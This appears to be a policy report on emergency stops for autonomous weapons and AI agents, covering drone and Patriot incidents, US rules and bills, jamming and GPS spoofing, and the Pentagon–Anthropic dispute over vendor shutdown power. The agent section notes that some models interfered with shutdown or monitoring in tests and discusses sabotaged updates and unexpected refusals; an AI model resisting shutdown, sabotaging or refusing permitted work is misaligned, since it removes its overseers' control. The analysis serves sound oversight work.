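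| Arrangement | Fails to stop when it should | Stops when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Two channels, either can stop | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 13,400 |

Letting either channel stop an unarmed drone over a city may be right, provided the stop is a controlled landing. A ship's missile defence needs an arrangement closer to the one in the last row, because a false stop during an attack could lead to the loss of the ship. The third channel adds weight, cost and maintenance, and the figures in that row get worse if the channels share a weakness.

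### When stopping failed or did harm

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed helicopter drone, in southern Maryland. About 75 minutes into the flight its operators lost the link. The drone was supposed to follow a preset routine and return to base, but it flew on for about 23 miles, entered the restricted airspace around Washington and came within about 40 miles of the city, The New York Times reported that month. Operators then regained control from another ground station and brought it back safely. The Navy blamed a software problem.

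The operator's command and the lost-link routine both failed on the same flight. The public account doesn't establish whether they failed for the same reason. A geofence might have turned the drone around, but it might also have failed if it had been part of the same flight software. The second ground station helped because it was separate equipment.

On 16 November 2013, the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was testing its combat system off Point Mugu, California, when a BQM-74 target drone malfunctioned and hit the ship's side. Two sailors had minor burns, and repairs cost about $30 million. According to press accounts of the Navy's investigation, the range's operators lost control of the drone and did not warn the ship in time for it to defend itself.

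The accident shows why a range needs a set distance at which everyone stops trying to fix the problem. In a simulated attack, a drone heading for the ship looks normal until very late. A drone at 450 knots covers a nautical mile every eight seconds. If operators need ten seconds to recognise a loss of control and the ship needs 15 to respond, the warning has to start when the drone is more than three nautical miles away. Twenty seconds of trying to regain the link would use up most of that distance.

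In a Navy trial off California in 2025, a drone boat stalled, and a second one rammed it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the first boat's software, Reuters reported that August. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued. A person familiar with both incidents told Reuters that they involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software.

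The Wall Street Journal later reported on a May 2025 exercise in which more than a dozen drone boats rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe. Other vessels could have hit the stationary boats, and crews had to tow them in. Anduril, which supplied the autonomy software, defended such failures as a normal part of testing.

Anduril has a point, since trials exist to find faults. But idling is safe for one boat in open water and much less so for a dozen in a busy area. A stopped boat should at least show lights and transmit its position, and the boats around it should treat it as an obstacle. To guard against a repeat of the towing accident, boats should have a simple switch that physically disconnects the engine so that no software command can start it.

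### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09 would have applied to few, if any, of these machines. It excludes unarmed vehicles such as the Fire Scout and the target drone, and there is no public evidence that the boats carried weapons.

For weapons its policy covers, the Department of Defense requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions, along with feedback on the system's status. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within its limits, it must also break off or get input from its operator. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

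Terminating one engagement doesn't stop the weapon, which may be free to look for another target. The directive doesn't specify which safe state should follow or how reliably a stop must work, although it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person intervene. For other weapons, a manufacturer could argue that a switch that works only before launch satisfies the rule on deactivation.

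The update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive that NSPM-11 ordered for September was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). No version is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules on deactivation have changed. NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle; the previous revision took more than ten years.

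The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced, would write much of the directive into law. It would require operators to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating a system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". The words "or illegal" go beyond the Pentagon's own principle and would cover a weapon that carries out an unlawful order exactly as its commander intended.

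However, the bill would exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary of defense finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. Read literally, the exemption would remove the requirement for any means of deactivation as well as for monitoring. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a manual override that remains compulsory until AI is about as reliable as manned systems.

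Congress could waive continuous supervision of an autonomous weapon and still require a way to deactivate it. Waiving supervision would save lives if an unsupervised interceptor hit fewer friendly aircraft than a supervised one. But average reliability is a poor reason to remove the ability to turn a weapon off. A weapon that fails less often can still fail badly, and a commander most needs to turn it off when it does, for instance after an update that puts the same fault into every unit.

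The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed text into its annual defence bill, along with parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's version would require methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes that enable manual control. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds, would have to check that the systems work against adaptive enemies. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive, with more freedom over the details.

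### Jamming and forged commands

The most serious military objection to an emergency stop is that an enemy might use it. An enemy could disable a fleet with a forged stop command, or block a genuine one by jamming. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Under a strict reading, a drone that returns home whenever someone jams its radio would violate that rule.

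Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operators. If it keeps going until it receives a stop command, jamming can prevent the operators from stopping it. It can instead be designed to continue only while it keeps receiving permission, an arrangement often called a heartbeat. This is safer for bystanders but worse for the mission, because jamming can then stop the drone.

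The length of the wait matters as well. Suppose a drone boat expects one signed message a second, and the link loses 10% of messages at random. If the boat stops after n missed messages in a row, the expected number of false stops per hour is about

3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

That is about three false stops an hour with n = 3, and one in roughly 300 hours with n = 6. At 30 knots, the boat travels only 93 metres during the six-second wait that n = 6 requires. A fleet of forty boats would still have a false stop about every eight hours of sailing. Real links also fail for longer periods, as when a boat passes behind a headland, so designers may need to set a much longer wait and accept that the boat will travel farther before it begins to stop.

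A compromise is for a weapon to lose some permissions but keep others when it loses contact with its operator. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would do this for uncrewed platforms. If its link were degraded or lost, a weapon could not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had already selected it. It could still fly home, or finish attacking a tank that the operator had picked before the link was jammed.

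Schiff's rule seems right for most strike drones, because an enemy would gain less from jamming and civilians would not face a weapon that chooses new targets while out of contact. But it would limit weapons meant to search deep inside enemy territory, where communication links are worst. A drone sent to find and destroy air-defence radars couldn't attack one that switched on after contact was lost. Uncrewed interceptors would have a similar problem with a missile launched after the jamming started, and the section on lost communications makes no exception for them.

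Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), instead calls for fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams, spoofs or otherwise attacks the system. This could work for a gun with a sailor standing beside it, but manual control of a remote drone would depend on the link that the enemy is jamming. The bill allows for this by requiring fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design", a phrase that could also excuse a manufacturer who left one out to save money.

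The bill's testing rules are more useful. Before the Pentagon fielded a weapon that can pick and strike targets without supervision, an independent team would have to attack it under realistic jamming, spoofing and loss of communications. Operators would also have to practise identifying and engaging targets by hand. The bill's incident repository would record cases in which a system selected a wrong target even if nobody fired, including those where an emergency stop prevented the strike.

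Forgery is easier to defend against than jamming. Each command can carry a cryptographic signature and a counter, which prevent an enemy from inventing a valid command or replaying an old one. But a unit with the wrong key can't stop its own drone, and neither can a nearby ally with no key. Giving every drone a different key limits the damage if an enemy captures one, but it also creates more keys to distribute and more chances of a mistake.

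Signatures on commands don't protect a machine from false satellite signals about its position. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its communications link, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false positions until it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has proved the Iranian account. But feeding false positions to civilian equipment is feasible. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend until a safety pilot took over.

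A return-to-base routine therefore depends on how accurately the drone knows where the base is. Encrypted military satellite signals are harder to fake. Designers can also compare satellite positions with inertial sensors, which measure the drone's own movements and need no outside signal. Inertial estimates drift, so a geofence that relies on them needs a wider margin the longer the flight lasts. Better sensors drift less, but they cost more than many cheap drones do.

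Checks on a stop command should be stricter the more harm a false stop would do. A forged order to loiter for 30 seconds does little harm if the drone then asks for confirmation, so the checks on it can be light, which also lets a real order through quickly. A self-destruct command should have much stricter checks. A timer or geofence that needs no radio can stop the drone when jamming blocks every command.

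In Ukraine, both sides have avoided radio jamming by steering some drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. An operator's stop command reaches the drone as long as the cable is intact. The spool adds weight and usually limits the range to a few tens of kilometres, and the cable can snag on trees or wreckage. If it breaks, the drone needs a safe state to default to, like any other drone that loses its link.

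## Whether a human supervisor can stop a system in time

An emergency stop works only if someone presses it soon enough. The time needed to stop an operator-supervised weapon has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, deciding to stop, sending the command and waiting for the machine to respond. Engineers can measure the last two on a test bench, but noticing and deciding usually take longer and vary much more.

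### What each second costs

Suppose a ship's defensive gun, firing 75 rounds a second, starts shooting at a friendly helicopter. The times below are invented but plausible for an alert operator. The last column shows how far a munition diving at 100 metres per second would travel in each of those times.

| Part | Time | Rounds fired | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2.0 s | 150 | 200 m |
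| Deciding | 3.0 s | 225 | 300 m |
| Sending the command | 0.4 s | 30 | 40 m |
| Machine's response | 0.6 s | 45 | 60 m |
| Total | 6.0 s | 450 | 600 m |

A gun that fires in short bursts might finish before the operator acts, and a munition that began its dive 500 metres from a bus would hit it a second before the stop took effect. Halving the time for the command and the response would stop the gun only half a second sooner, which is about 38 fewer rounds fired. A clearer display that cut the decision time from three seconds to one would stop it two seconds sooner, which is 150 fewer rounds.

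An operator who supervises several weapons takes longer to notice a fault in one of them. If she watches four screens in turn, for five seconds each, she will miss the start of three in four faults. She may take up to 15 seconds to return to the right screen, and the munition could have travelled 1.5 kilometres by then.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led a review of the shootdowns. He had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode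 in crowded airspace.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

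The battery's crew queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that answers with a code, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the men on board. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

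The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds, perhaps because he was counting from a later moment. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

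Commanders then ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted another check before anything fired. The engagement software stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an incoming missile, and the command centre labelled it as one. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each report made the other operators more confident that they were tracking a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The operators took the reports as independent confirmation, but all came from Patriot units, which could share the same weaknesses.

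According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Central Command's summary says instead that the centre ordered two missiles launched. It also says operators mistook the jet for a missile, while Hawley says radar interference created a false track and, with no missile there, the interceptor homed in on the jet.

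If Hawley is right, the standby order failed because it left the automatic mode in place. The order added a human step, but the officer who took that step did not know or did not remember that it would fire the weapon. Semi-automatic mode would have required someone to authorise the shot explicitly. If Central Command is right, even semi-automatic mode might not have saved White, because everyone in the chain believed they were firing at a real missile.

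After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so there was only one mistaken shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. But the mistakes made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%), because almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended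 better identification equipment and more operator control.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning. Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. People who have watched for hours without seeing a fault become slower to spot one. The general who asked for Hawley's review described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

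Better software can make both problems worse. Earlier research found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

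In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians in trials where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI experience.

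The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and the paper counts 516 of these. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, only about 524 trials would have had any AI advice, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would have been counted as rejecting its advice.

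*Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that giving participants more detail eliminated this difference, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. The comparison does not show how often participants would catch a wrong target.

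Both studies are evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a computer suggests. But the cadets judged each aircraft before seeing any advice, whereas the Patriot crews saw the computer's label first and had little else to check it against. The cadets' survey took only about 12 minutes, which is too short to test vigilance on a long watch.

### When to stop under doubt

An operator who suspects a fault can make two mistakes: stopping a healthy system or leaving a faulty one running. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if the system were faulty. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *pH*. The operator should stop when *pH* is larger, which means when

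*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a commander assigns 100 points of harm to a faulty gun hitting a friendly helicopter, and 300 to the damage the ship would take in a missile attack with the gun off.

| Situation | Cost of a needless stop | Harm from a fault | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime exercise | 1 (lost training time) | 100 | 1% |
| War patrol, no attack in sight | 10 | 100 | 9% |
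| Missile attack under way | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The 10 points for the patrol are based on a one-in-30 chance that an attack comes while the gun is off. An operator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault should stop the gun during the exercise and on patrol, but keep it firing during the attack.

If only half of stops came in time, a stop would prevent 50 points of harm on average instead of 100, and the thresholds would rise to 2%, 17% and 86%.

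The rule also helps explain the Patriot crews' training. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths. If a missile puts 1,000 lives at risk and firing by mistake puts two aircrew at risk, a crew should fire unless it is at least 99.8% sure that the target is not a missile. But the crew that shot down the Tornado thought the missile was heading for their own battery, where far fewer lives were at stake, so they should have needed much less certainty than that to hold fire.

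The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting is often the best choice when the threat is slow or the operator can hold fire and resume quickly. Nobody can do this calculation in ten seconds, so commanders have to decide beforehand how bad each outcome would be and turn those judgments into simple orders, such as "during exercises, stop if in doubt". They also have to change those orders when an attack ends, or crews will keep using combat thresholds when most of the aircraft around them are friendly.

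### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike. The new text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's story. The doctrine says that in current practice a human initiates actions, while a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

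Having a person monitor attacks rather than start each one would change what happens when that person does nothing. No strike happens if an operator who has to start it is distracted, but with monitoring alone, the strike goes ahead unless the operator notices a problem and completes all four parts of a stop in time.

The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the chapter, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes the future. But the statement does not define "critical",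 and a person could be "in the loop" by approving each target or by approving a mission in which software picks the targets.

Senator Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate is more demanding. The accountable person or chain of command would need the "authority and practical ability" to override, deactivate or terminate a system as well as pause it. They would also need training in how the system fails and, where technically feasible, access to the information behind its important outputs. But the bill sets no time limit, so a general could have the ability to stop a weapon while the operator at the console, who has five seconds to act, must call for permission.

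The Pentagon could make "practical ability" measurable by requiring crews to stop a weapon in time in at least 95% of unannounced trials. To show this with 95% confidence, a crew would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. A crew that failed once would need more trials. A weapon that no crew could stop in time would need stricter limits on where and when it may fire.

### Is supervision a real safeguard?

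Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that it is largely unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that designers have largely set the conditions for meaningful oversight by the time a weapon enters service, so it recommends certification before the government awards a contract. A stop control also cannot help with options that a commander never sees, and War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the choices before a commander realises there is a choice to make.

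Career incentives may discourage intervention too. A commander who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can say he used the best tool available, according to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*

The case for supervision is that people can catch errors designers did not foresee and can learn to do it better. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias could work. That hope is reasonable, but the study did not test a specific training course, and West Point cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides training.

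More human control is not always safer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

A supervisor who catches only some faults is still worth having, provided that designers don't relax other safeguards because she is there. Someone who stops three in ten faulty attacks prevents harm, but an approval process that assumes she will stop all ten is dangerous. Officials should rely on supervision only when crews have shown they can stop the system in the time available and can check its output against information from another source. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the most useful human decision is often whether to switch it to automatic.

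Supervision also does little about the risk that worries Shereshevsky most. He writes that human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. A supervisor might correctly approve every one, and the force could still cause far more destruction than it could have before.

### What training and drills can add

By 2003 Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An Army inquiry also criticised the emphasis on rote drills, which gave crews little practice at recognising when a procedure did not fit.

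The Army later added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But Hawley found that similar errors were still too frequent when the Army tested new Patriot software several years after the war. Ten years after that review, he wrote that courses were still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

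The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, but nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Navy's inquiry called the shootdown entirely avoidable and found that the captain did not have a clear picture of events, training had been rushed and equipment had failed, according to the Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

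Drills should therefore include surprises. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and instructors could similarly add false missile tracks to a simulated watch. If a false track appears once in 1,000 real watches, most operators will never see one on duty, but a simulator can show them one every few weeks. Using fake tracks on live equipment would be riskier, because a crew might dismiss a real missile as part of the drill or fire at a fake one.

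Instructors also need to score needless stops as well as missed faults. A crew that learns to stop at every odd reading will do well in a drill that contains only faults, but will then shut down a working missile defence during an attack. Mixing realistic attacks with false ones, and changing the stakes between exercises, would let operators practise applying different thresholds. Timing each of the four parts separately would show whether a slow crew needs more practice, a clearer display or fewer weapons to watch.

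## Shutting down AI software, and who holds the power to do it

It is harder to be sure that an AI agent has stopped than that a ship's gun has, because a sailor who switches off the gun can see that it is no longer firing. Suppose a transport command uses an agent to plan cargo flights. Forty copies run at once, each under the login of the planner who started it, so the flight database records the agent's changes as the planner's own. At any moment, several copies have cancelled one aircraft but not yet booked another. Every hour, the fuel office's software reads the new schedule and sends out tankers to match.

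If the agent starts overloading aircraft, administrators can switch it off without causing a crash. But they then have to find all forty copies, separate the agent's changes from the planners', finish or undo the half-done jobs, and tell the fuel office to ignore the schedule. This kind of software is in a safe state only when planners can take over with records they trust.

### Six ways to stop an agent

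The mildest option is to pause a task. The AI copy working on it stops after its current step and keeps its place so that it can resume. The other 39 copies keep running, and anything the paused copy has already handed to another program still goes ahead, such as an email queued for the morning. Many databases let only one user edit a record at a time, so a paused copy may keep a planner from fixing the record it was working on. After a three-hour pause, the copy may resume with a plan for aircraft that have already left.

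Revoking credentials should stop every copy from changing anything, but often not immediately. Many systems check a login once and then issue a temporary pass, called a token, which might stay valid for an hour. If the forty copies got their tokens at different times, the average token has 30 minutes left when an administrator disables the accounts. At three changes a minute each, the copies could still make

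40 × 3 × 30 = 3,600

changes. The administrator therefore has to cancel the tokens as well as the accounts. Because the copies borrowed the planners' logins, this also locks out the planners just when the command needs them to take over. Giving the agent accounts of its own avoids that problem.

Blocking a tool takes away only the ability that tool provides. Without the booking tool, the agent might still read the database and recommend flights, which is useful if the recommendations are sound and only the booking is faulty. If the recommendations are faulty, planners may still type them into the database by hand.

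Reverting to an earlier version of the model leaves the newer version's work in place. The overloaded flights stay in the schedule, and any notes the newer version saved for later use remain for the older version to read. The older version also has to work with the current database and tools, and if a vendor hosts the model, it may already have retired that version.

Isolating a network cuts an AI agent off from everything outside it, but the agent keeps running and can still change any database it can reach inside. Its outgoing messages may wait in a queue and all go out when the connection returns. Isolation can also shut out network defenders at another base, who may be the best people to look for an intruder.

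Withdrawing the model removes it from service for everyone. Programs that rely on it then fail, or switch automatically to another model that nobody has tested for the job. But copies that other offices have downloaded or adapted keep running until somebody finds and deletes them.

Whichever method they use, administrators should check the flight database's logs to confirm that an agent has stopped, since the agent's own report may be wrong. Some models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring in tests, so the stop controls should be somewhere the model cannot reach.

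Withdrawals of AI software are rarely public, but one began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The order followed a contract dispute, not a malfunction. Agencies carried it out differently, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Department of Defense gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

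An agency can evidently block a model within hours, but replacing it in every system that depends on it may take months. The 180 days was the time allowed, so some offices may have needed far less. Still, an agency that waits for a shutdown order before listing its dependencies is starting too late.

### Where the model runs

Some of these methods are available only to whoever runs the computers. The table shows who can usually use them under three hosting arrangements, although contracts vary.

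| | Vendor's own servers | Government account in a commercial cloud | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The vendor, for all customers at once. An agency can block only its own users | The agency. The cloud company can also suspend the account | The government, or the contractor that runs the network |
| Who can change it | The vendor | The cloud company decides which versions to offer, and the agency chooses among them | The government or its contractor, by installing a new model |
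| Who can recall it | The vendor | The cloud company, usually at the vendor's request | The government. The vendor can only ask |

The government has had access to Claude in more than one of these ways. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts from CDC staff. That version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adjust the CDC's access.

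The Pentagon has used a separate set of models, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down these models once they are on the department's systems. Anthropic cannot see what users type either. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The models do not change by themselves. To update one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

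A vendor still has some power over a model it cannot reach, because it decides how to train the model before delivery. If training has taught a model to refuse a task, the model will refuse it on an isolated network too. For a commander in the middle of an operation, an unexpected refusal may be as bad as a shutdown. Testing the model on realistic tasks before deployment helps protect against this, but it will not cover every task that comes up in a war.

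Isolation also delays fixes. If commercial customers expose a flaw in the software, the classified copy will have the same flaw until somebody tells the government and the government acts. A private company may still be able to shut down the classified copy, because contractors run some classified data centres with their own cleared staff.

Armed forces can lose access to a hosted model even if nobody switches it off. Iranian drone strikes earlier in 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A second site or a smaller model on local computers would help in such an outage, but banning vendors' off switches would not.

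### The clause in NSPM-11

The White House's NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

Those last six words come directly after "materially modify", so a lawyer could argue that they apply only to modifications. On that reading, a company must have no ability to disable the system, even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum instead describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", which would allow a vendor to keep a switch that works only after an official agrees to its use.

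The clause is about whether a company can shut a model off, which is a stricter test than whether it promises not to. Yet agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contract can forbid a shutdown without removing the company's ability to carry one out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, so a strict reading would keep vendor-hosted models out of any mission that depends on them. The clause doesn't define dependence, but a mission would probably count as depending on the flight-planning agent and not on a chatbot that tidies up memos.

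Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. They can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a vendor to warn the government about a dangerous flaw. It also does not name the official who would approve a shutdown, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

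In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both link these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

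In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, in talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

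Anthropic's stated reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company argued that existing law does not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei also said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

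Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that the department needed unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and that no vendor could hold a veto. As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is what they proposed, it would have been unworkable in combat, where a crew may have seconds to act. But the limit was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department's systems.

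On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump issued his order on 27 February, and in early March Hegseth formally excluded the company under two laws on supply-chain risk.

The government's case at first relied heavily on the fear that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. Michael wrote on 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and on 17 March that the company was "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off. At a hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not do this to a deployed model, and the government's lawyer did not dispute it, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic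 blacklisting by Pentagon*. By 24 March, Michael was writing only about updates. The department later argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a new version before delivering it.

Any supplier's update could be sabotaged, and tests might miss it if the model misbehaved only in rare circumstances. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its argument depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

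The courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

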